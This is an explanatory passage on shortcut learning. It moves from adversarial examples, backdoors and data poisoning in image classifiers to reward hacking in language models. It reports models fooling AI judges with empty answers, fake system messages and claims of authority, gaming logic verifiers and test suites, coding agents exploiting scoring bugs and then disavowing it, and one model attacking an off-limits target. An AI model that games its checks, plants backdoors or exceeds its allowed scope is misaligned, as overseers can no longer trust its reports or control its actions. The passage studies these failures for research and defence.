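A feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a faint pattern shifts each value by 0.01 in one direction for cats and in the other for dogs. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides the shift in any single value. If that variation is independent from one value to the next, averaging along the pattern reduces it to 0.2/√3072 ≈ 0.0036, and a network that does this can tell cats from dogs about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change each value by just 0.03 can turn a shift of +0.01 into −0.02, so that the pattern indicates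 the other animal. The same change would barely affect a visible difference of 0.5.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network. They then altered each training image slightly so that this network assigned it to a chosen class, and relabeled the image as that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labeled images.

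One version of the experiment assigned each new label at random, and the other used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "frog". The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
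| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because it lets the visible shapes predict the new labels perfectly. A network that learned those shapes would call ordinary dogs "frogs" and score close to zero. To recognize an ordinary frog, the network must have learned something that the altered dog pictures share with real frogs.

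Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain useful features that people cannot see, and that networks use them even when visible features are available. ERM rewards both kinds equally. If designers want a network to recognize animals by their visible shapes, the hidden features are shortcuts, because they work on an i.i.d. test but fail when an attacker changes them. A person searching the images for suspicious cues could not list these features.

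Hidden features also help explain why one alteration can fool many networks, because networks trained on similar data would tend to learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Leaked cues and plain errors

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that visible features explain part of the result with random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but altering each image towards its new label might move the feature by 0.1 in that direction, which restores a correlation of 0.1. A network can learn from this weak correlation and then recognize ordinary cats, in which the feature has its full value. Under a fixed rule that swaps the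 two classes, the correlation would be −1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so the feature would still indicate the opposite label.

Goh measured the leak with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. When trained on the CIFAR-10 images with random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary images. When trained on the images labeled by the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 63.3% in the table therefore overstates what hidden features contribute, but the leak doesn't explain the 43.7%.

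Nakkiran (2019) raised a more basic objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by producing adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of them fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of standard adversarial examples. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly and gave the rule's answer for 75.9%. Because the alterations contained no useful features, the network had learned the visible shapes instead.

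Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. His images were either entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise, and 10% had the wrong label. Small changes to the images flipped a trained network's answer on almost every test image, although a simple classifier for this task can withstand changes 90 times as large. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile later, as it memorized the wrong labels.

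Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that fixing a network's errors will not get rid of adversarial examples as long as the network also uses fragile features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of why alterations transfer between networks, since a new network learned nothing from the alterations that fooled only one network.

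Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. They repeated the original experiment and got similar scores (62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule). They then checked whether adversarial examples for one network also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random seeds. They counted an example as a bug if it barely changed the other four networks' outputs. Bugs made up 64.3% of the successful examples when the attack could change each brightness value by at most 1 step out of 255, but only 0.2% when it could change each value by up to 8 steps.

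Bugs exist at 8 steps, the size Nakkiran used, but a standard attack rarely finds them because useful features are easier to exploit. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds, so the exact shares depend on where they set the cutoff.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

The existence of fragile features doesn't explain how a network represents them or why such small changes have such large effects. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to the way networks store information. A layer with a few hundred dimensions can represent thousands of features by giving each one a direction, but the directions then have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

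aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the true strength of the feature, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum adds interference from every other feature i. An ordinary image activates few features, so the interference is small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.1 and the attacker activates each of them by 0.1, the interference adds up to 1, as much as a fully active "ostrich" feature.

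In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network easier to fool. They couldn't control superposition in a full-sized image network, but they observed that adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features in its last stage as ordinary images did. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between features in a simple network to predict which alteration should work best, and the alterations an attack produced closely matched the prediction. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

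Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as an addition to the earlier explanations, and it does fit with fragile features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two through adversarial training, the most common defence, which trains a network on the most damaging alteration of each image:

minimize over θ the average of (maximum over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y))

A network trained this way stops using fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

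In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation. They estimated that the images an ordinary network confidently calls "cat" vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of cats vary in roughly 20. Most images in the larger set look like noise to people, and the set fills so much of the space that any picture is close to one of its members. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to fool, but even the most robust remained far from human vision more than a decade after researchers discovered the problem.

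Both sides of the 2019 dispute were partly right. Networks use real but fragile patterns, and they also make errors that don't correspond to anything in the data. Researchers still haven't agreed on which mechanism matters most.

### Hidden patterns without an attacker

Fragile features can also cause failures that nobody intended. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five kinds of small medical images. On chest X-rays, a network trained on the altered images detected pneumonia with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They used random labels, so some of this accuracy may have come from visible features.

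Their comparison with adversarial training avoids that problem. On tissue images, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When the researchers degraded the test images with effects such as blur, noise and compression, the ordinary network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. The adversarially trained networks did better on degraded images in four of the five datasets, all except pneumonia. Fragile features therefore raise the i.i.d. score and usually lower the o.o.d. score, as other shortcuts do. The degradation was artificial, though, and Mouton and colleagues did not test scans from other hospitals.

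Such features may also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 2,140 correctly. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 photographs let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly.

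Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to hidden patterns that point to the wrong class. But they selected the photographs because the network got them wrong, so almost any change to the images could only improve its score. It is harder to dismiss their finding that cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this group while others joined it, leaving its size almost unchanged. Altering the images corrected one set of errors but exposed another, much like the trade-offs between cues in UrbanCars.

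### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker who can influence the training data can create a shortcut instead of looking for an existing one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes accidental spurious correlations, which arise from careless data collection, from intentional ones. Data poisoning can add a correlation that does not exist in the world, such as one between a small symbol and the label "safe".

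A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker puts a trigger in some training examples that have a chosen label, and the model learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. In an example from Communications of the ACM, adding pictures of Wonder Woman in distinctive glasses to the training data, even in almost imperceptible form, can make a system identify anyone who wears such glasses as Wonder Woman.

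Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using the trigger, because doing so reduces the error on the examples that contain it and has no effect on the others. Like the chance details that a model uses to memorize exceptions, a trigger may never occur naturally again, but someone can deliberately add it to an input.

Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could reverse the fixed-rule experiment by imperceptibly altering every CIFAR-10 training image and leaving the labels correct. The trained network would then give a predictably wrong answer for 43.7% of ordinary images, such as "deer" for a dog. A developer with clean test images would notice these errors immediately. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until someone uses the trigger.

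The main practical difference between planted and accidental shortcuts is that an attacker knows the planted cue from the start and can choose one that hardly ever occurs naturally. At first, nobody knows about an accidental shortcut, but its cue is usually common, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, so testing the model on data from elsewhere has a fair chance of changing the cue and exposing the problem. Scans from ten other hospitals would probably not contain the attacker's cue either, so a model with a backdoor would pass those tests too.

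A backdoor can even raise a model's score on an i.i.d. test. If the developer sets aside part of the poisoned data for testing, the examples with the trigger carry the attacker's label there too, so the model is marked correct for following the trigger. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanation tools offer little help to people who don't already suspect a cue. A developer who has the training data can at least search it for odd examples, which isn't possible for someone who downloads only the finished model.

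### Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

Searching a finished model for backdoors has theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company training a classifier for a client can include a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find. The client could try any feasible number of inputs without finding one on which the model differs from an honest version. For some simple types of model, inspecting the weights would not help either.

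The proof applies to an attacker who controls the whole training process. It rules out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. Some backdoors may still be detectable, and one planted through a few poisoned images may well leave traces. But a client could know that a backdoor might exist and still be unable to find it, whereas the obstacle with accidental shortcuts was that nobody could think of every cue.

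### Artifacts in security classifiers

Attackers can also benefit from shortcuts that nobody planted. Classifiers that detect fake audio or malicious software learn from imperfect datasets, and attackers have a reason to look for their weaknesses. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (Müller, Burgert and colleagues, 2023) describes one case in the most established dataset for detecting synthetic speech. Genuine recordings usually began with a short silence, while synthetic ones had little or none. Detectors learned to use the length of the silence, and removing the silence made their performance up to five times worse.

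*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in malware detection. If researchers take most of their harmless Android apps from Google's store and most of their malicious ones from elsewhere, a detector can learn to recognize the store. This is the same mistake as collecting positive and negative X-rays from different hospitals. Unlike a patient, however, a malware author can adapt to the classifier, and one who discovers the artifact can exploit it every time.

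### Shortcuts that protect data

Müller and colleagues proposed using planted shortcuts to defend labelled pictures against being copied in bulk to train models. Companies that publish such pictures, including car dealers and dating platforms, often find that others have copied them this way. The method adds a faint pattern to each picture, which depends on the picture's label. People can still use the website normally, but a model trained on the copied pictures learns the pattern and fails on pictures without it.

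They tested four patterns that imitate ordinary camera faults. The accuracy of a standard network on clean images fell as follows:

| Pattern added to the training images | COVID-19 X-rays | Ten classes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.2% |
| Slight change of colour | 34.1% | 47.5% |
| Distorted border, as from a lens | 35.0% | 84.2% |
| Specks of dust | 35.8% | 88.1% |
| Faint noise, as from a faulty sensor | 33.7% | 40.4% |

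Every pattern reduced the network to guessing among the three X-ray classes. On the ImageNet photographs, the dust did not lower accuracy and the lens effect lowered it only slightly. This fits the finding that networks ignore a spurious cue when the intended feature is easier to learn. Müller and colleagues recommend the sensor noise, which reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 15.2% on 8,000 photographs from a large online car dealer.

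The defence is harder when the owner doesn't know which label the copier wants to predict. To protect five yes-or-no attributes in a collection of celebrity faces, the noise had to encode 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

The copier's network now relies on a shortcut the copier doesn't know about. A test on pictures set aside from the copied data would show excellent accuracy. Müller and colleagues describe the patterns as difficult to detect with explanation tools, though their measurements suggest otherwise. With one tool, the explanations from two networks trained on clean data differed by 7.5 units, while those from a clean network and one trained with sensor noise differed by 15.9. But the copier has no network trained on clean data to use for that comparison. A small set of clean pictures from another source would be enough to reveal the poor accuracy, and a copier who then suspected a pattern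 might try to filter it out.

### Rare cues and worst cases

Developers usually judge a model by its average error. If a cue occurs in a share p of ordinary inputs, that average is

(1 − p) · e₀ + p · e₁

where e₀ is the error without the cue and e₁ the error with it. Suppose that a model is wrong 2% of the time without the cue and always wrong with it. If the cue appears in one input in a million, the average error is 2.0001%. A random test of 10,000 inputs has only about a 1% chance of including the cue even once, and a developer with limited time could reasonably decide to ignore it.

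This reasoning depends on p staying small. Someone who knows the cue and can add it to inputs can set p to 1 for those inputs, which makes the error on them 100%. Any cue that an outsider can add is therefore part of the model's attack surface, however rare it is in the data. Training can sometimes have the same effect as an attacker, when it rewards a model for whatever a flawed scoring system accepts.

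## Language models trained against an AI judge, and which loopholes they find

In the earlier cases, a shortcut had to rely on a cue in a fixed set of training examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a set because the model writes its own answers. A scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn high rewards more common. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

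Scoring is easiest when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. When a program can't check the answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the answer and a reference solution and decides whether they match. If it wrongly accepts some kind of worthless answer, the model being trained can learn to produce that kind of answer as a shortcut.

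In the main experiment below, a language model writes 76,800 new answers during training, and any of them may happen to exploit a flaw in the judge. Training then makes similar answers more common. This process can uncover flaws that nobody knows about, but it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives occasionally.

### Judges that accept empty answers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checkers with AI judges in mathematics. The rule-based checkers often rejected correct answers. The AI judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training, so rewards could rise without real improvement.

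*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often AI judges accepted answers with no content. GPT-4o accepted answers that were only punctuation up to 35% of the time. Two large open-weight models accepted an opening phrase with nothing after it up to 60% to 90% of the time.

These tests show what a judge accepts, but not which flaw a model will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict that before training began. They took 14 families of worthless answers from the two earlier papers. Some contain only punctuation, random characters or the opening of an explanation. Others assert that the answer is correct, imitate a system message or give the judge instructions.

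### Measuring exposure

The answering model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and the task was to solve mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The model produced the 14 patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers.

Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the patterns into the model. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless answers that followed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models so that each pattern appeared once at each percentage, regardless of how easily it fooled a judge.

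They then measured two rates for each pattern. The first, p, is the share of the starting model's answers that follow the pattern. The second, a, is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. With N answers per training step, the pattern's exposure is

exposure = N × p × a

This is the number of rewards the pattern should receive per step at the start of training. N was 256 because each step used 32 problems with 8 answers each.

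The table shows two starting models that Lyu and colleagues trained against the same judge. They had seeded only two patterns in each.

| Starting model | Pattern | Share of answers (p) | Acceptance rate (a) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

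For the claim of authority, 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3. Model A exploited the claim of authority first, although the judge accepted empty explanations more often. Model B produced fake system messages more often than empty explanations, but it exploited empty explanations first.

### Which pattern came first

The main experiment had 36 training runs and seven judges. Four judges each trained the three seeded models on hard problems and, separately, on easy ones, for 24 runs. The other three judges trained the same models on hard problems only, for another 9. The last 3 runs used an unseeded model. The judge's verdict was the only reward, while a hidden program checked whether the answers were correct.

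Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when, in two tests in a row, the share of all test answers that were wrong, fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs, and never with the unseeded model. They also did six runs with two seeded patterns, like those in the table above, and four in which a rule blocked one pattern. The table below shows how often each measure identified the pattern that the model exploited first.

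| Runs with exploitation | Highest exposure | Highest acceptance rate | Most frequent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two seeded patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last two rows make the simpler measures look worse than they usually would, because Lyu and colleagues chose those runs so that the measures would disagree. The main runs are a fairer comparison, but all 12 came from three starting models. The acceptance rate was also nearly as good as exposure at separating the patterns that models exploited from those they did not, with an AUC (the measure used for the pneumonia detectors) of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

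A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it, with an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted a lone punctuation mark as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

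Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would start. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the model exploited it. We would expect this if exploitation began after a pattern had been rewarded a certain number of times, though that number varied from 234 to 804 in the main runs.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

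The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem. It calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. In a group of 8 where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

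A pattern also has to score above the group average for training to reinforce it. If the judge accepts a pattern 50% of the time, training will usually reinforce it on hard problems and weaken it on easy ones, where honest attempts succeed more often. Difficulty may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of runs, though, because the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources.

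### Blocked patterns and later takeovers

Developers who discover a loophole can block it with a rule. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first, and it exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. As with the image models trained on UrbanCars, removing one shortcut left the others available.

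The wrong prediction came from one of these last two runs. A fake system message had the highest remaining exposure, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems. But the judge also accepted 26% of the starting model's answers overall, so the pattern gained little and stayed rare. The model instead exploited a claim of authority, which ranked third by exposure.

Exposure also does not predict what happens after the first pattern takes over. Lyu and colleagues seeded each of four runs with two patterns, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The more frequent pattern took over first in all four runs. In three of them, the other pattern overtook it later, after 10, 20 and 130 steps, and had replaced it by the end of training. The patterns that overtook had starting exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46.

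The group average explains the reversal. At first, the judges accepted about 22% of answers, so a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate did much better than average. Once that pattern filled most of each group, the average approached 61%, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate, such as the empty explanation at 90%, could become more common. The model also had to still be producing that pattern by then. In the fourth run, it had stopped producing empty explanations, so the first pattern stayed in place. A ranking made before training is therefore a poor guide to which loophole a model will be using at the end.

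### Loopholes outside the list

The experiment used one small model, 300 training steps and one kind of mathematics problem. The patterns were also far more common than they would naturally be, replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. The runs with only two patterns were more realistic in this respect, because the patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

Exposure ranks only loopholes that someone has already named, just as the measures for images compare only known cues. It cannot be used to find new loopholes. It also doesn't provide an estimate of how many are missing from the list, whereas software engineers try to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

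A short list of patterns can also make a judge look safer than it is. Lyu and colleagues tested a recent judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. They calculated that its exposures were too low for a model to exploit within their training time, and did not train against it. These low rates are good evidence about the 14 patterns, but a larger model might find a different one.

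### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A checker that is an ordinary program, not a language model, can also contain a loophole. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains, some travelling east and some west. The models had to find a rule that explained the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A program checked only whether the model's rule gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

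To detect this, Helff and colleagues checked each answer again after renaming the trains and their cars, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the new one.

GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 of 1,000 puzzles, while the smaller GPT-5 nano took it on 368. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning setting, but did on 32 puzzles at the medium setting and 83 at the highest. More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. Some answers made the list look like a rule by writing the names into a logical formula.

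Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with automatically checked rewards take these shortcuts, because none of the others did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they had to guess how the closed models were trained, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had such training took no shortcuts either.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one trained with the original check and the other with the renamed trains. After about 250 steps, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500, the gap between the two was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap.

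### When a faulty checker does little harm

Some flaws earn rewards without becoming more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a common benchmark. Each task comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. For comparison, Zhang trained the same models with about 105 tests per task.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the original model and counted those that passed the small test set but failed the large one. This count predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a correlation of 0.80. Unlike the exposure study, this method needed no list of error types, but it did need a better set of tests for comparison.

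After 400 steps, the model trained on the small test sets scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than the one trained on the large sets. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded did not grow during training. Results were similar for two other models. Unlike a punctuation mark that can fool an AI judge on hundreds of problems, each error here was probably specific to one task, so a program that happened to pass three weak tests was no use on other tasks.

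Close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Zhang was less confident that the programs caused the other failures, because the larger test sets also have faults.

### Paying for claims that no one can check

Tests can prove that a program has a bug, but they cannot usually prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a model earns a reward b for calling a program correct, which nobody checks, and r for reporting a bug with an input that demonstrates it. On a program with a bug, the unchecked claim always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the demonstration works, which happens with probability p. To a first approximation, training favours honesty when

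p × r / b > 1

One code model could demonstrate a bug 73.5% of the time. If a demonstrated bug and an unchecked claim both received a reward of 1, an honest attempt at a demonstration would average 0.735 and the unchecked claim would receive 1, so training would favour the claim. Raising r, the reward for a demonstrated bug, to 2 would bring the honest average to 1.47, which is more than the claim would receive.

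In tests on code, logic problems and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. The model also stayed honest in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because it became better at demonstrating its answers before the bluffs took over. But a very high reward for bug reports, at a ratio of 3, led two code models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer can predict this loophole from the rewards alone, but only after noticing that one of the answers earns a reward without a check.

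### Why more training data cannot reveal the errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can tell from the training record alone whether any accepted answers are wrong, even if the record includes every problem, answer, verdict and change to the model. A wrong answer that the checker accepts earns the same reward as a correct one, so training proceeds identically in either case. More verdicts from the same checker do not help, just as more examples from the same distribution could not identify the stable cue in the coloured digits.

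Moya and colleagues also worked out when errors spread. Let q be the share of errors among accepted answers. In a simplified model of training, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same. Errors that are already common therefore tend to become more common. The first term can counteract this if learning to give correct answers also moves the model away from the errors.

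One experiment demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each question included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. This case is deliberately extreme, since copying the hint was easy and the starting model had already learned to produce such errors.

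To remedy this, Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers with a reliable check and trained the model away from the errors they found. Correctness rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The proof doesn't rule out a person noticing the errors by reading the answers, because a person would have knowledge the checker lacks.

Another language model can sometimes do this work. *EvilGenie* (2025) evaluates coding agents in an environment where gaming the tests is easy. It reports that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of gaming, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. However, that judge was checking for a known kind of cheating, and a model trained to satisfy it could learn to exploit its flaws too.

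### Coding agents that game their tests

Coding agents, which write and run software largely by themselves, also exploit flaws in how people score them. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluator METR described models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that scored 100% on a contract-analysis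 test by finding stored answers, and 68.1% without access to them. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% on one benchmark under standard conditions and 82.0% under stricter ones. On another benchmark, Cursor's own model had the largest gap between the two conditions of any model tested. Newer models do not always cheat more. In a test on very difficult hacking exercises, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted, off-limits target in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two such targets and does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere.

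### A reward for goblins

Some flawed rewards favour cues that nobody would think to list as possible shortcuts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that affected its public models. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A few months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

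The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, although the reward had never applied to them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own responses as training examples helped spread it.

Users and employees noticed the problem because goblins are an odd thing to mention. A preference for some ordinary word would have been much harder to spot. Only after people noticed, OpenAI compared answers with and without the words and found that the reward was responsible. Further searching also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality.

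## Firefox in 2026 and the unknown attack surface of software

OpenAI discovered its goblin reward only after people had noticed the goblins. Security engineers try to find a program's flaws before an attacker does. In 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used AI models to search for such flaws, and in April it fixed more security bugs than in the previous 15 months combined.

### The ways in and the flaws behind them

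A system's attack surface is everything an adversary could use to attack it. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed a way to compare attack surfaces because they thought the usual measures of security were inadequate. A count of known bugs leaves out the ones developers haven't found, which an attacker may use. It also treats all bugs alike, although some are much easier to exploit. Howard and colleagues instead counted features that attackers often use, such as open network sockets, guest accounts and weak access controls.

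They scored versions of Windows on 20 such features. A default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored much better than earlier versions. Turning on Microsoft's web server software made its score only slightly worse, but made the score of Windows NT 4.0 much worse.

The 20 features came from expert knowledge of Windows and of past attacks on it, so the method was hard to apply elsewhere. When Manadhata and Wing measured four versions of Linux, they found it impractical to list everything the system could do and settled for 14 classes of past attack. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) then replaced the history of attacks with a general definition in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*:

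attack surface = ⟨M, C, I⟩

M is the set of entry and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send data out. C is the set of channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker can reach that code. I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files and cookies, that both the attacker and the system can access. An entry point can be indirect. If the code that receives a user's login details passes them to an authentication module, the module code that handles them is also an entry point.

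Developers can list these things for a program of moderate size, and Manadhata and colleagues measured the attack surfaces of two file-transfer servers and two mail servers. But the list doesn't include the vulnerabilities. A large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage, though Manadhata and colleagues stress that it doesn't imply there are many.

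Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability by comparing the program that exists with the one its designers intended:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Here Beh is the set of all sequences of steps a program can go through, so Vul contains everything the real program can do that the intended one cannot. In their example, a program should process any text of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can send a longer text containing code, which the program then runs. The entry point is the same in both versions, so listing the attack surface would show where the text comes in but not that the check was missing.

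### 423 fixes in one month

In 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in Firefox each month, according to the figures that the software developer Simon Willison lists from Mozilla's chart. The number rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla explains the April total in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*:

| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April 2026 |
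|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Claude Mythos Preview is a model from Anthropic. Fuzzing had long been one of Mozilla's main methods. It means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it fail.

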